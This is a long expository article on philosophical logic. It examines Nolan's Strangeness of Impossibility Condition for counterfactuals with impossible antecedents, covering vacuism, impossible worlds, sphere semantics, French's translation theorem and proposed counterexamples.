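# Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition and its critics

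## Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". Logicians write it A □→ B, with A as the antecedent and B as the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, whatever its consequent. Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) rejects that result and extends the theory to include impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. It also proposes, more tentatively, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, on which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Several philosophers accept impossible worlds but reject the condition.

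A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is absolutely impossible, not just impossible given the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) illustrates the weaker sense with a traveler stuck in Paris traffic half an hour before a flight, who may say there is no way to reach the airport, although a teleporter would make it possible. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* gives "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" as a metaphysical example of a counterpossible and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" as a mathematical one. Antecedents that only break a law of physics, such as travel faster than light, usually do not count.

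### The standard truth condition

The standard theory of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Stalnaker asked how a person decides whether to accept a conditional. His answer, adapted from Frank Ramsey, is that the person adds the antecedent hypothetically to their beliefs, adjusts the rest just enough to keep them consistent, and considers whether the consequent is then true. To explain what makes a conditional true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. The conditional is true if the consequent holds at the world most similar to the actual one in which the antecedent holds.

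Lewis's 1973 book on the subject opens with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, describes as a prototype of the whole class. Lewis took it to mean roughly that kangaroos topple over in any possible state of affairs where they have no tails and which resembles the actual one as closely as their having no tails allows. With the differences between the two authors set aside, the truth condition is this:

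A □→ B is true just in case B holds at all the closest possible worlds where A holds.

Closeness is similarity to the world of evaluation in the respects that matter for the counterfactual. Stalnaker assumed that a possible antecedent always picks out a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Lewis also allowed for cases with no closest worlds, only closer and closer ones, so he preferred a comparative version, on which the counterfactual is true if some possible world where A and B both hold is closer than every possible world where A holds and B does not.

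Now let A be impossible.

1. A holds at no possible world, since that is what being impossible amounts to.
2. For A □→ B to be false, there would have to be a closest possible A-world where B fails.
3. There are no possible A-worlds, so there is none where B fails.
4. A □→ B is therefore true. Nothing in the argument depended on B, so A □→ not-B is true as well.

The third step uses the ordinary logic of "all". Kocurek observes that if there are no zebras in an office, then "all" the zebras in the office are wearing pants. Lewis's comparative version does not yield the result by itself, because it requires a world where the antecedent holds. Lewis added a clause that makes the counterfactual true when there is no such world. In a paper on ordering semantics, Lewis calls such a counterfactual vacuous, meaning that it is true regardless of its consequent.

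Stalnaker's formal theory also makes every counterpossible true, but in a different way. It includes one "absurd world", where contradictions and all their consequences are true, and it selects that world only when the antecedent is impossible. Every consequent holds there, so the conditional is true whatever its consequent. The orthodox theory thus included an impossible world from the start, but only one, so it treated all impossible suppositions alike.

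### Hobbes and the sick children

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square equal in area to a given circle. No such construction is possible. Suppose that Hobbes had nevertheless managed it, and kept it a secret. Nolan contrasts two counterfactuals:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children living in the South American mountains in those days would not have cared.
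- If Hobbes had squared the circle, everything would have been the case.

The counterfactual about the children seems true, and the one about everything seems false. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) sharpens the contrast by comparing "would have cared" with "would not have cared". The children would not have known about the construction, so it seems plainly wrong that they would have cared. On the standard theory, however, it is true both that they would have cared and that they would not have.

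Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true, as the standard theory implies. Non-vacuism is the view that some counterpossibles are false and others are true for a substantive reason.

Lewis was fairly relaxed about accepting vacuism. In a passage that Kocurek quotes, he wrote that when faced with a supposition one cannot really entertain, one may say with a shrug, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" According to *Counterpossibles and Similarity* (Vander Laan 2004), Lewis also thought that although nobody would normally assert that if there were a largest prime number, pigs would fly, nobody would confidently deny it either, so there was little harm in letting it come out true. Lewis admitted that these reasons were not decisive, and offered an alternative analysis on which every "would" counterpossible is false.

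A firmer argument for vacuism starts from entailment. It infers A □→ B whenever A strictly implies B, that is, whenever no possible world has A without B. An impossible proposition strictly implies everything, so vacuism follows. The non-vacuist has to reject the inference. Vander Laan does so on the grounds that closeness depends on what speakers care about on a given occasion, and they do not always care most about preserving every entailment.

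Vacuists still have to explain why some counterpossibles seem false. As Kocurek reports, Timothy Williamson answers that people follow a rule of thumb that treats A □→ B and A □→ C as inconsistent whenever B and C are inconsistent with each other. The rule works only when A is possible. On this account, we accept that if Hobbes had squared the circle, the sick children would not have cared, and so we wrongly reject the claim that they would have. Berto and colleagues object that the rule should then make "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seem to conflict with "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining", but it doesn't. Williamson replies that people can override their rules of thumb. That may be so, but Kocurek remarks that it then becomes hard to see what could count as a counterexample. Another difficulty is that many philosophers still judge some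 counterpossibles false, even though they know the antecedent is impossible and are not misled by vacuously true generalizations such as those about "all the zebras".

Single examples probably cannot settle the matter, since each side has something to say about them.

### Reasoning about theories that could not be true

Nolan bases the case against vacuism on how people reason about impossible theories. They do this regularly, accepting some conclusions and rejecting others.

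Logic is one area. Classical logicians infer p from not-not-p, and intuitionists hold that the inference sometimes fails. At most one party is right about what follows from what, and the other holds a theory that could not have been true. Each can nevertheless work out what the other's theory involves. "If intuitionistic logic were correct, the law of excluded middle would fail" is a sound report of the rival view, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the same sentence with the law of explosion in place of excluded middle is a mistake. (Excluded middle is the principle that either p or not-p; explosion is the principle that a contradiction entails everything.)

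Nolan considers two ways to deny that the parties really disagree. The first is to say that a rival logician has changed the subject, for example by using "true" to mean "provable". This is sometimes correct, but as a general account it treats real disputes as misunderstandings. The second, harsher reply is that the rival is talking nonsense. This would mean that whole schools of logicians only seem to communicate with one another, which Nolan thinks is close to a conspiracy theory.

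Mathematicians disagree about the axiom of choice in set theory. Both the axiom and its negation are consistent with the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, if those axioms are themselves consistent, so neither side has made a formal error. But if mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side in a genuine dispute about which sets exist has an impossible theory. A Platonist might answer that there are many universes of sets, one for each system. Nolan replies that each side would then still be wrong to call the other's axioms false, and that this mistaken claim would be necessarily false.

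Metaphysics provides similar examples. Nolan believes that Leibniz's and Spinoza's systems are both necessarily false, but says it would be absurd for a historian of philosophy not to agree that different things are true according to each.

Nolan does not accept proofs by contradiction as evidence that some counterpossibles are true and others false, though they look like the most obvious evidence for this. A mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime, reasons carefully to an absurdity, and concludes that there is none. It would be unacceptable to write "suppose there is a largest prime; so the moon is made of green cheese; so there is no largest prime", even though, classically, anything follows from an impossible supposition of this kind. Nolan explains the difference without distinguishing true from false counterpossibles. Every step in both proofs may be valid, but the first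 proof is better because its steps are obviously valid, which a proof needs if it is to convince anyone.

This is a real concession, but the set-theoretic cases suggest that a vacuist cannot extend it to all discriminating talk about the impossible. The obviousness of some deductions does not seem to explain why we accept some of these counterfactuals and reject others. The axiom of foundation rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. Suppose that the axiom is necessarily true. Nolan holds that if it were false, there would be a set of the kind it forbids, but 1 would still not equal 2. Yet someone who accepts the axiom can combine it with its denial to get an immediate contradiction, then derive "1 = 2" in a step or two by classical logic. These steps are about as obvious as any deduction. "If foundation were false, 1 would equal 2" seems wrong because it relies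 on the axiom we were asked to give up, and the explanation from obviousness does not account for that.

Later writers have looked for the same practice in the sciences. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) point out in *Counterpossibles in Science* that if scientists reason non-vacuously with counterpossibles, then vacuism is a poor description of how people reason and also a poor standard for how they should reason, at least for anyone who takes scientific reasoning to be a model of good reasoning.

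### What impossible worlds are, and how many there are

None of this commits anyone to believing in impossible worlds, just as talk of what might have been does not by itself commit anyone to believing in possible ones. Nolan claims only that if possible worlds are a useful device for handling possibilities, impossible worlds are useful in the same way, and that they would add almost nothing to what most philosophers already accept.

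Lewis would have had great difficulty accepting impossible worlds, because he held that other possible worlds are concrete universes like our own, with real blue swans in some of them. A concrete impossible world might have to contain something that literally is a swan and literally is not, and then a contradiction would be true. Most philosophers who use possible worlds think of them as abstract representations, such as sets of sentences. A set of sentences that represents a round square table is not itself round or square, and is no more problematic than any other set. Anyone who accepts the consistent sets has very likely accepted the inconsistent ones already.

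Some authors reserve the term "impossible world" for worlds that break a law of logic, or that make a contradiction true. Here the term covers any way things could not have been. If it is metaphysically necessary that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, then a world where someone else painted it is impossible, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it violates no logical law.

Nolan proposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. His formal model is even more permissive and puts no constraints on what is true at such a world. A conjunction can be true there when neither of its parts is, and a proposition can be both true and false, or neither. Vander Laan is slightly stricter and assumes that, for every proposition, each world contains it or its negation.

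The new truth condition drops the word "possible" from the old one, so A □→ B is true just in case B holds at all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where A holds. Vander Laan shows that Lewis's comparative version must compare worlds where B is true with worlds where B is not true, rather than with worlds where not-B is true. For example, "if France both were and were not a monarchy, it would be a monarchy" surely ought to be true. At the closest worlds where the antecedent holds, France is a monarchy and also is not one. If the truth of "France is not a monarchy" at such a world were enough to make it a counterexample, the sentence would be false.

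The truth of these conditionals then depends on which impossible worlds are closest to the actual one. What Nolan calls the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true, is about as unlike the actual world as possible. A world just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is far less strange, and one where, in addition, later mathematicians never proved the task impossible may be less strange still. At the closest of these worlds, no sick child in the mountains takes an interest in geometry, and not everything is true. So the conditional about the children is true and the one about everything being true is false, as they seemed to be. Stalnaker's theory evaluates every conditional with an impossible antecedent at the absurd world, whereas Nolan's evaluates most of them at closer worlds where not everything is true.

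Nolan offers no formula for measuring closeness, which a skeptic may find unsatisfying. But the original theory had none for possible worlds either. It relied on judgments of similarity that speakers make easily, even though philosophers struggle to spell them out.

### Why classical logic survives

Nolan thinks we can admit worlds where contradictions are true and still hold that a contradiction entails everything. Some logicians have argued from such worlds to paraconsistent logics, which drop that principle. But validity can be defined using only possible worlds. On this definition, an argument is valid if, in every model, its conclusion is true at every possible world where its premises are true. The familiar rules for "and", "or" and "not" hold at all possible worlds, so every classically valid argument in those terms remains valid. Impossible worlds affect what is true at a possible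 world only through counterfactuals.

Berto and colleagues use the same definition and give a model with one possible world and one impossible world. Let A be a logical falsehood that is true at the impossible world, let B be false there, and let the impossible world be the one we consult when we suppose A. Then A □→ B is false at the possible world. The argument from A to B is still valid, since no possible world has A true and B false. So A entails B even though the corresponding counterfactual is false, and the logic of entailment is unchanged.

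Nolan also doubts that weakening logic would help. Paraconsistent logicians can reason about true contradictions, but they usually keep the rule that "A and B" entails A. We can also reason about impossible situations where that rule fails. In one system of logic, even the inference from A to A is invalid, and we can ask what would be the case if that system were correct. A logic that held in every such situation would have almost no rules. Nolan concludes that it is better to apply logic to possible situations and use counterfactuals to reason about impossible ones.

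### The trouble with kangaroos

But the truth condition now ranges over impossible worlds whatever the antecedent is, and nothing said so far stops those worlds from affecting whether ordinary counterfactuals are true.

The worlds where kangaroos have no tails include impossible ones where, as French (2024) puts it in *Reflection*, they are inconsistent objects that both have and lack tails. Because these kangaroos also have tails, they might well stay upright. If a world where they do is among the closest, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is false.

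Vander Laan raises the worry in a general form. Suppose a person did not jump from a thirteenth-story window this morning. There is an impossible world exactly like the actual one except that the proposition that the person jumped is also true there. Since this world seems to differ from the actual one by only a single proposition, no other world where the person jumped seems closer. But the person does not fall at that world, so "if this person had jumped, this person would have fallen" comes out false. The proposition that the person did not jump is also still true there, so "if this person had jumped, this person would not have jumped" comes out true. The same construction would work for nearly any false antecedent.

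Vander Laan answers that closeness cannot be measured by counting propositions. Suppose two possible worlds differ on the truth value of some proposition P. For every proposition Q on which they agree, they differ on "Q if and only if P". They therefore differ on at least as many propositions as they agree on, and since there are infinitely many propositions, they differ on as many propositions as there are in total. Counting would make all other possible worlds equally far from ours, which would ruin Lewis's theory even without impossible worlds.

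The argument removes one reason to think that the nearest worlds where kangaroos have no tails are impossible, but it does not guarantee that they are possible. Without some such guarantee, the impossible worlds used to handle the Hobbes example could produce wrong results for counterfactuals that the standard theory handled well.

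## What the condition says and which logic it preserves

Under Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition (SIC), any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Kangaroos could have lacked tails, so there are possible worlds where they have none. By SIC, all of these worlds are closer than any world where kangaroos both have and lack tails, so the inconsistent worlds don't affect whether a counterfactual beginning "If kangaroos had no tails" is true.

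The condition has some intuitive support. A person who says "if I had no legs, I could not walk" ignores worlds where they both have legs and have none, and worlds where walking is a mathematical operation. But Nolan offers SIC only as a conjecture about how people judge similarity, and he suspects it has exceptions.

SIC is a strong conjecture. It implies that a possible world with no stars and quite different laws of physics is closer to ours than a world exactly like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle. But it does not rank the impossible worlds among themselves, so it does not affect the earlier treatment of Hobbes and the sick children.

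### Spheres

Nolan states the condition precisely by using Lewis's spheres. A sphere around a world i is a set of worlds lying within some degree of closeness to i. The spheres are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. A world v is closer to i than w is if some sphere around i contains v and not w. The truth condition for counterfactuals at a possible world i is then:

A □→ B is true at i if and only if either no sphere around i contains a world where A is true, or some sphere around i contains a world where A is true and B is true at every such world in that sphere.

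Nolan's first version instead required the material conditional "A ⊃ B" to be true throughout the sphere. Under that requirement, even A □→ A could be false, because "A ⊃ A" can fail at an impossible world. Nolan suggested the version above to fix this.

A further assumption, weak centering, requires that i belong to every nonempty sphere around i, so no world is closer to i than i itself. This makes modus ponens valid, so if A and A □→ B are true at i, B is too. Another assumption, universality, requires that every world, possible or impossible, belong to some sphere around i.

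The two versions of the condition are as follows:

- **SIC:** for any possible worlds i and v and any impossible world w, if v and w both lie in spheres around i, then some sphere around i contains v and not w.
- **Lesser Strangeness of Impossibility Condition (LSIC):** under the same suppositions, no sphere around i contains w and not v.

LSIC allows a possible and an impossible world to be equally close, and SIC does not.

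Weiss, in *Semantics for Counterpossibles*, states SIC more compactly as the condition that the set of all possible worlds is one of the spheres around i. Given universality, this is equivalent to Nolan's formulation. By Nolan's formulation, for any possible world v and any impossible world, there is a sphere that contains v and excludes the impossible world. Intersections of spheres are spheres, so intersecting these spheres over all impossible worlds gives a sphere that contains v and no impossible world. Unions of spheres are also spheres, so the union of the resulting spheres over all possible worlds v is a sphere that contains exactly the possible worlds.

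Both conditions apply only when i is possible. Nolan considers dropping that restriction and finds that, if there are any impossible worlds, the extended SIC cannot hold together with both universality and weak centering.

1. Suppose that j is an impossible world, and let v be any possible world.
2. By universality, v and j both lie in spheres around j.
3. By the extended SIC, some sphere around j contains v and not j.
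4. That sphere is nonempty, so by weak centering it contains j, which contradicts step 3.

The extended condition would make every possible world closer to j than j is to itself. The extended version of LSIC avoids this contradiction, because the smallest sphere around j could contain j and all the possible worlds. But it conflicts with Lewis's stronger centering assumption, which says that j alone forms a sphere. Neither extension seems worth much effort, since Nolan's model puts no constraints on which counterfactuals are true at impossible worlds.

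### How closure fails and how SIC restores it

Closure is the rule that if some counterfactuals with the same antecedent are true, then so is any counterfactual with that antecedent whose consequent follows logically from their consequents taken together. It holds on the standard theory because whatever follows logically from what is true at a possible world is also true there, which need not be the case at an impossible world.

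Nolan imagines an electron in a distant galaxy that both has and lacks negative charge. If there were such an electron, then there would be such an electron. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including that the person considering the example is a tap-dancing squid. By closure, if there were such an electron, that person would be a tap-dancing squid. But in the closest worlds with such an electron, the contradiction is confined to the distant galaxy, so this conditional is false.

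Closure can also fail when the consequents are consistent. Suppose that only two propositions were true: that there is a red rose, and that there is a red apple. This is impossible, since the existence of a red rose entails many other truths. On that supposition, there would be a red rose, and there would be a red apple. These consequents together entail that some flower is the same color as some fruit. But this third proposition is not true at the closest world where the supposition holds, because only the first two are true there.

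Nolan thinks we can still draw consequences from impossible suppositions. For example, if someone would become rich by proving that π is rational, we can infer that they would also own more than five dollars' worth of property. This inference is reasonable because the closest worlds with such a proof are disorderly only in parts of mathematics. But it depends on what the antecedent is about, and no rule of logic guarantees it.

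SIC restores closure when the antecedent is possible. Suppose A is true at some possible world and A □→ B is true at i. Then some sphere around i contains A-worlds, all of which are B-worlds. If that sphere includes impossible worlds, we can replace it with the sphere of all possible worlds, which is smaller and still contains an A-world. Either way, we have a sphere of possible worlds where every A-world is a B-world. If C follows from B, then C is also true at those A-worlds, so A □→ C is true at i. More generally, deleting the impossible worlds from the model would not change the truth value of any counterfactual, as long as every antecedent involved is possible.

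### A model with four worlds

In the following model, worlds have numbered distances from the actual world, @. Each sphere contains the worlds within a given distance of @, so the sphere of radius 1 contains @ and b.

| World | Kind | Distance from @ | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|
| @ | possible | 0 | Kangaroos have tails and stay upright. |
| b | possible | 1 | Kangaroos have no tails and topple over. |
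| c | impossible | 2 | Kangaroos both have and lack tails, and stay upright. |
| d | impossible | 3 | Kangaroos have tails. Hobbes secretly squares the circle, and the sick children do not care. |

SIC holds around @ because both possible worlds are closer than either impossible one. Kangaroos lack tails at b and c, but b is closer, so "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true. "If kangaroos both had and lacked tails, they would topple over" is false, because c is the closest world where its antecedent holds. At d, the sick children do not care about Hobbes's construction, so it is false that they would have cared. The model therefore gives the standard result for the ordinary counterfactual and non-vacuist results for the counterpossibles.

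If c is instead at distance 1, it ties with b, which violates SIC but not LSIC. The closest worlds where kangaroos have no tails then include c, where they stay upright, so the ordinary counterfactual is false. The necessary truth N, that no kangaroo both has and lacks a tail, is not true at c. So "if kangaroos had no tails, no kangaroo would both have and lack a tail" is also false, although its antecedent is possible and its consequent is necessary. Closure fails too. It is true that if kangaroos had no tails, they would have no tails, and N follows from that consequent because a necessary truth of logic follows from anything, yet the counterfactual with N as its consequent is false.

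Nolan accordingly says that LSIC offers much less reassurance than SIC. Popieluch (2018), in *Context-indexed Counterfactuals and Non-vacuous Counterpossibles*, likewise warns that falling back on LSIC risks losing much of Lewis's analysis of ordinary counterfactuals. The risk is limited, because LSIC lets an impossible world tie only with the remotest possible worlds. For example, if we add a possible world at distance 2 where tailless kangaroos use crutches to stay up, then c, at distance 1, is closer than a possible world, which LSIC forbids. If no possible worlds are remotest, LSIC implies SIC. LSIC still loses inferences that SIC preserves, because an inference is valid only if it holds in every model, including small ones like the model without the added world.

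### The formula that expresses SIC

Write ◇A for "it is possible that A", □A for "it is necessary that A", and → for the material conditional. French gives this formula as the one that corresponds to SIC:

◇A → (□B → (A □→ B))

The formula means that if A is possible and B is necessary, then B would be true if A were true. It corresponds to SIC in the sense that it is true for every A and B exactly when the spheres satisfy SIC. The tie between b and c, for example, violates SIC and makes the formula false when A is "kangaroos have no tails" and B is N.

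Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, had matched SIC with a different formula:

(A □→ B) → (◇A → ◇B)

Williamson's formula means that nothing possible counterfactually implies anything impossible. It is true whenever SIC holds, but French points out that it corresponds to the weaker LSIC, not to SIC, and notes that a paper French had co-written strongly implied the same mistake. Under LSIC, any sphere that contains an impossible world contains all the possible ones. Suppose that A is possible and A □→ B is true. Then the sphere that makes A □→ B true must contain a possible world where A is true, and B is true there too. This argument works even if some possible and impossible worlds are equally close.

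Moving c around in the model separates the two formulas. "Holds" in the last two columns means that every instance is true at @.

| Distance of c | SIC | LSIC | ◇A → (□B → (A □→ B)) | (A □→ B) → (◇A → ◇B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 1 | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| ½ | fails | fails | fails | fails |

At distance ½, c is the closest world where kangaroos have no tails. The conditional "if kangaroos had no tails, they would both have and lack tails" is then true, although its antecedent is possible and its consequent is impossible.

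SIC also preserves some features of the standard logic that not everyone wants. Whatever is necessary is possible, so French's formula lets us infer A □→ B from □A and □B. Weiss objects to this inference. Let A be "either there is a counterexample to the law of excluded middle or there is not", and let B be "there is no counterexample". If the law is necessary, so are A and B, yet it seems wrong that if there either were or were not a counterexample, there would not be one. Weiss thinks we should consult worlds where each alternative holds, including impossible ones. Popieluch replies that the example contains no counterpossibles and that Lewis's original theory also validates the inference. So the problem does not originate with SIC, but SIC prevents us from using impossible worlds to solve it.

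### The objection that the logic is too weak

Vacuists have an argument from logic as well as from semantics. Berto and colleagues quote Williamson's complaint, from a 2007 book, that non-vacuism would be unattractive if it rejected elementary principles of the logic of counterfactuals. Closure is a natural candidate for such a principle. So is the principle that French calls Vacuity, □B → (A □→ B), which is the formula for SIC without the requirement that A be possible. Together with the principle of identity, A □→ A, they yield vacuism:

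1. Suppose that A is impossible. Then □(A → B), since no possible world has A without B.
2. By Vacuity, A □→ (A → B).
3. By identity, A □→ A.
4. B follows from A and A → B together, so by closure A □→ B.

A non-vacuist therefore has to give something up, and Berto and colleagues show that dropping Vacuity alone is not enough. In classical logic any contradiction entails any other, so even without Vacuity, identity and closure imply that if 2 both were and were not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues keep identity and classical logic but reject closure. They do not see this as a drawback, since the cases where closure fails are the ones that motivated non-vacuism.

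They then use SIC to recover what is useful in the rule. If C follows from B₁, …, Bₙ, their restricted closure principle is:

◇A → (((A □→ B₁) and … and (A □→ Bₙ)) → (A □→ C))

An inference that is valid on the standard theory becomes valid again once we add the premise that the antecedent is possible. Popieluch notes that an inference needs one such premise for each counterfactual in it, including those embedded in larger sentences. We rarely state these premises when we reason about kangaroos, because nobody doubts them.

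### French's translation

French turns this reply into a theorem about two logics. The vacuist logic, modeled on one that Williamson favors, adds identity, Vacuity, closure and a rule that lets logically equivalent antecedents replace each other to a basic logic of possibility and necessity. The non-vacuist logic keeps identity but restricts the other three principles to possible antecedents, so the formula for SIC takes the place of Vacuity. French shows that this logic does not prove that all counterpossibles are true, using a model of one possible and one impossible world from a 2022 paper by French, Girard and Ripley.

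The translation replaces every counterfactual A □→ B with

◇A → (A □→ B)

and leaves everything else as it was. It works recursively, which means that it also applies to counterfactuals inside A and B. For example, if A, B and C contain no counterfactuals, A □→ (B □→ C) becomes ◇A → (A □→ (◇B → (B □→ C))). The theorem is that the vacuist logic proves a sentence if and only if the non-vacuist logic proves its translation.

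French shows that every vacuist theorem has a provable translation by going through the vacuist's proofs step by step. The translation of identity is ◇A → (A □→ A), which follows from identity itself. The translation of Vacuity is □B → (◇A → (A □→ B)), which is the formula for SIC with its conditions reordered. Wherever the vacuist applies closure, the non-vacuist can apply the restricted version.

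In the other direction, if the non-vacuist logic proves the translation of a sentence, the vacuist logic proves that translation too, since the non-vacuist's principles are the same or weaker. In the vacuist logic, every sentence is equivalent to its translation, because adding "if A is possible" makes no difference when counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true anyway. So the vacuist logic also proves the original sentence.

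A non-vacuist can therefore treat the vacuist as right about a slightly different conditional. French's example is "if Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised", which the vacuist accepts and the non-vacuist rejects. Its translation is equivalent to "either the feat is impossible or the original counterfactual is true", which both accept because the feat is impossible. Vacuism, the principle that if A is impossible then A □→ B, becomes "if A is impossible, then if A is possible, A □→ B", which is a trivial truth of propositional logic.

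This is a good answer to the charge that non-vacuists cannot explain why ordinary counterfactual reasoning works, but it does not recover everything Williamson wanted from the stronger logic. Williamson uses the unrestricted link between strict implication and counterfactuals to define necessity in counterfactual terms, as part of an account of how we know what is possible. One candidate definition equates □A with "not-A □→ A". If A is necessary, not-A is impossible, and a non-vacuist need not grant that A would still be true if it were false. The translated definition avoids this problem, but it contains ◇, so it presupposes the notion it was supposed to explain.

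### When nobody knows whether the antecedent is possible

The restricted rules help only a reasoner who can tell that the antecedent is possible. French acknowledges this, saying that the translated inferences preserve truth in contexts where the antecedents are clearly possible. Often this isn't clear. Williamson describes someone who has read too many unreliable webpages and suspects that Plato was Socrates. If distinct people are necessarily distinct, "if Plato had been Socrates" introduces a counterpossible, but this person is in no position to know that.

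Even when we do not know whether a counterfactual's antecedent is possible, SIC lets us draw some conclusions. If the counterfactual is true and its consequent is impossible, its antecedent is impossible too. Suppose we accept that if Hobbes had squared the circle, π would have been the solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Since π could not have been such a solution, Hobbes could not have squared the circle.

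Reasoning from an unsettled hypothesis is harder to defend. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Nolan treats it as a disputed axiom, like the axiom of choice. Suppose a set theorist argues that if the hypothesis were true, B would be true, and that C follows from B, so C would be true as well. A vacuist can accept this argument at once. A non-vacuist who relies on the restricted rule first needs the premise that the hypothesis is possible. Proofs that it is consistent with the standard axioms do not establish that premise, because the same can be proved of its negation, and if mathematical truths are necessary, only the true one of the two is possible. The set theorist would then have to settle the hypothesis to justify reasoning from it.

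The difficulty remains after the translation. The set theorist's sentence becomes "either the continuum hypothesis is impossible, or if it were true, C would be true", and if the hypothesis is false, the first alternative alone makes that sentence true. A non-vacuist can still defend the original inference, as Nolan defends the one about π and the five dollars, by arguing that the closest worlds where the hypothesis holds are orderly enough for C to be true whenever B is. But SIC does not rank impossible worlds against each other, so it does not settle which of them are closest.

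## Counterexamples, and whether the condition is true by definition

If SIC holds, no counterfactual with a possible antecedent and an impossible consequent is true. A single true one would therefore refute both SIC and LSIC. Nolan and Vander Laan each offer candidate counterexamples.

### Nolan's doubtful cases

Suppose experts come to regard intuitionistic logic as a much better basis for mathematics. It leads to breakthroughs in many fields, and the best minds use it to make important technical advances that they would not have made otherwise. Nolan thinks it might then be appropriate to say that intuitionistic logic has turned out to be correct after all, because the results of inquiry as a whole may be evidence about which logic is correct.

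Suppose also that classical logic is necessarily correct. The events in the antecedent could still have happened, since experts can be wrong and a wrong theory can be fruitful. By SIC, the closest worlds where these events happen are possible worlds, and classical logic is correct at all of those. The intuitionists in those worlds have been extraordinarily lucky with a mistaken logic. SIC therefore makes the conditional false, and a classical logician can dismiss it without considering the details. Someone who accepts the conditional seems to have a different world in mind, where intuitionistic logic succeeds because it is correct rather than by luck. That world is impossible but otherwise ordinary.

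Nolan's other example concerns an admirer of the logician Kurt Gödel. The admirer believes that Fermat's last theorem is necessarily true. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The admirer also believes that if Gödel had come to believe any mathematical proposition, it would have been true. So, on the admirer's view, if Gödel had believed the theorem to be false, it would have been false. By SIC, the closest worlds where Gödel believes this are possible worlds where the theorem is true and Gödel is mistaken. The admirer finds it more bizarre for Gödel to be mistaken about this than for the theorem to be false.

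If the conditional is an appropriate thing to say given the admirer's other beliefs, then the admirer is treating SIC as having exceptions. Nolan makes this point without claiming that the admirer is reasonable. It matters because Nolan takes SIC to describe how people judge closeness, and regards its exceptions as a "sociological matter". People mostly treat possible worlds as closer than impossible ones, and doing so is much more convenient, but they don't have to do it every time.

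Nolan also concedes that the conditional about intuitionism may be evidential, meaning that it is about what to conclude if we learn that the antecedent is true. Such conditionals can easily have a possible antecedent and an impossible consequent. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and the Analysis of Necessity* (2006), gives the example of the yellow stuff that people use for jewelry and fillings. If that stuff is not in fact a metal, then gold is not a metal. It is possible that people use a yellow non-metal for these purposes, but impossible that gold is not a metal. The corresponding counterfactual is false, because if people had made their jewelry and fillings from yellow plastic, gold would still have been a metal. SIC applies only to counterfactuals, so the evidential conditional is not a counterexample to it.

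This is a good reply to the intuitionism example. At the closest possible worlds where the new logic succeeds, people have some reason to think it is correct, and a defender of SIC can say that we mistake having that reason for the logic being correct. The reply fits the Gödel example less well, because the admirer already has a firm opinion about the theorem and is not asking what to conclude from Gödel's beliefs. In that case, it seems easier to say that the admirer is wrong.

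### Vander Laan's computer program

Vander Laan gives a reason to think that a speaker can be right to treat an impossible world as closest. Which worlds are closest depends on which similarities matter in the conversation. The philosopher W. V. Quine contrasted two claims about what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War, one that he would have used the atom bomb and the other that he would have used catapults. The first is true in a discussion of how great commanders would have used the weapons available in Korea. The second may be true if we care more about what Caesar knew about weapons. Under Lewis's rule of accommodation, listeners assume that a speaker means to say something true and, where they can, adopt a standard of closeness that makes it true.

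Since the standards vary so widely, Vander Laan expects some of them to put impossible worlds closer than possible ones. In his example, a student writes a program that searches for proofs in a formal system. The system's Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove that sentence. The student includes a command to print "I have proved my Gödel sentence!" if the program ever proves it. The instructor points out that the command is superfluous, because if the program executed it, the system would have proved something it couldn't prove.

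The antecedent is possible, since a malfunction could make the program execute the command, but the consequent is impossible. By SIC, the closest worlds where the program executes the command are possible ones. At those worlds, the computer has malfunctioned or someone has interfered with it, and the system has not proved its Gödel sentence, so the instructor's remark is false. But the remark seems true, and it can be true only if some impossible world where the program finds the proof is closer than every possible world where it executes the command.

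Vander Laan considers the reply that context adds unstated conditions to the antecedent. On this view, the instructor means "if the program executed the command while the computer was working perfectly and nobody was interfering". That antecedent is impossible, so the example does not bear on SIC. Vander Laan agrees that speakers sometimes leave part of an antecedent unstated, but thinks it would be surprising if they could never combine a possible antecedent with an impossible consequent.

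It is hard to choose between these accounts, because both predict the same answer from the instructor. If a student asked about malfunctions, the instructor would probably say that they didn't mean that kind of case. But the reply that the antecedent contains unstated conditions creates a problem for anyone who values SIC for its logic. The restricted closure rule applies only when the antecedent is possible, and if antecedents can contain unstated conditions, we can't always tell from a speaker's words whether the rule applies. For example, "The program executes the print command" describes something possible, but on this reply the instructor's real antecedent is impossible.

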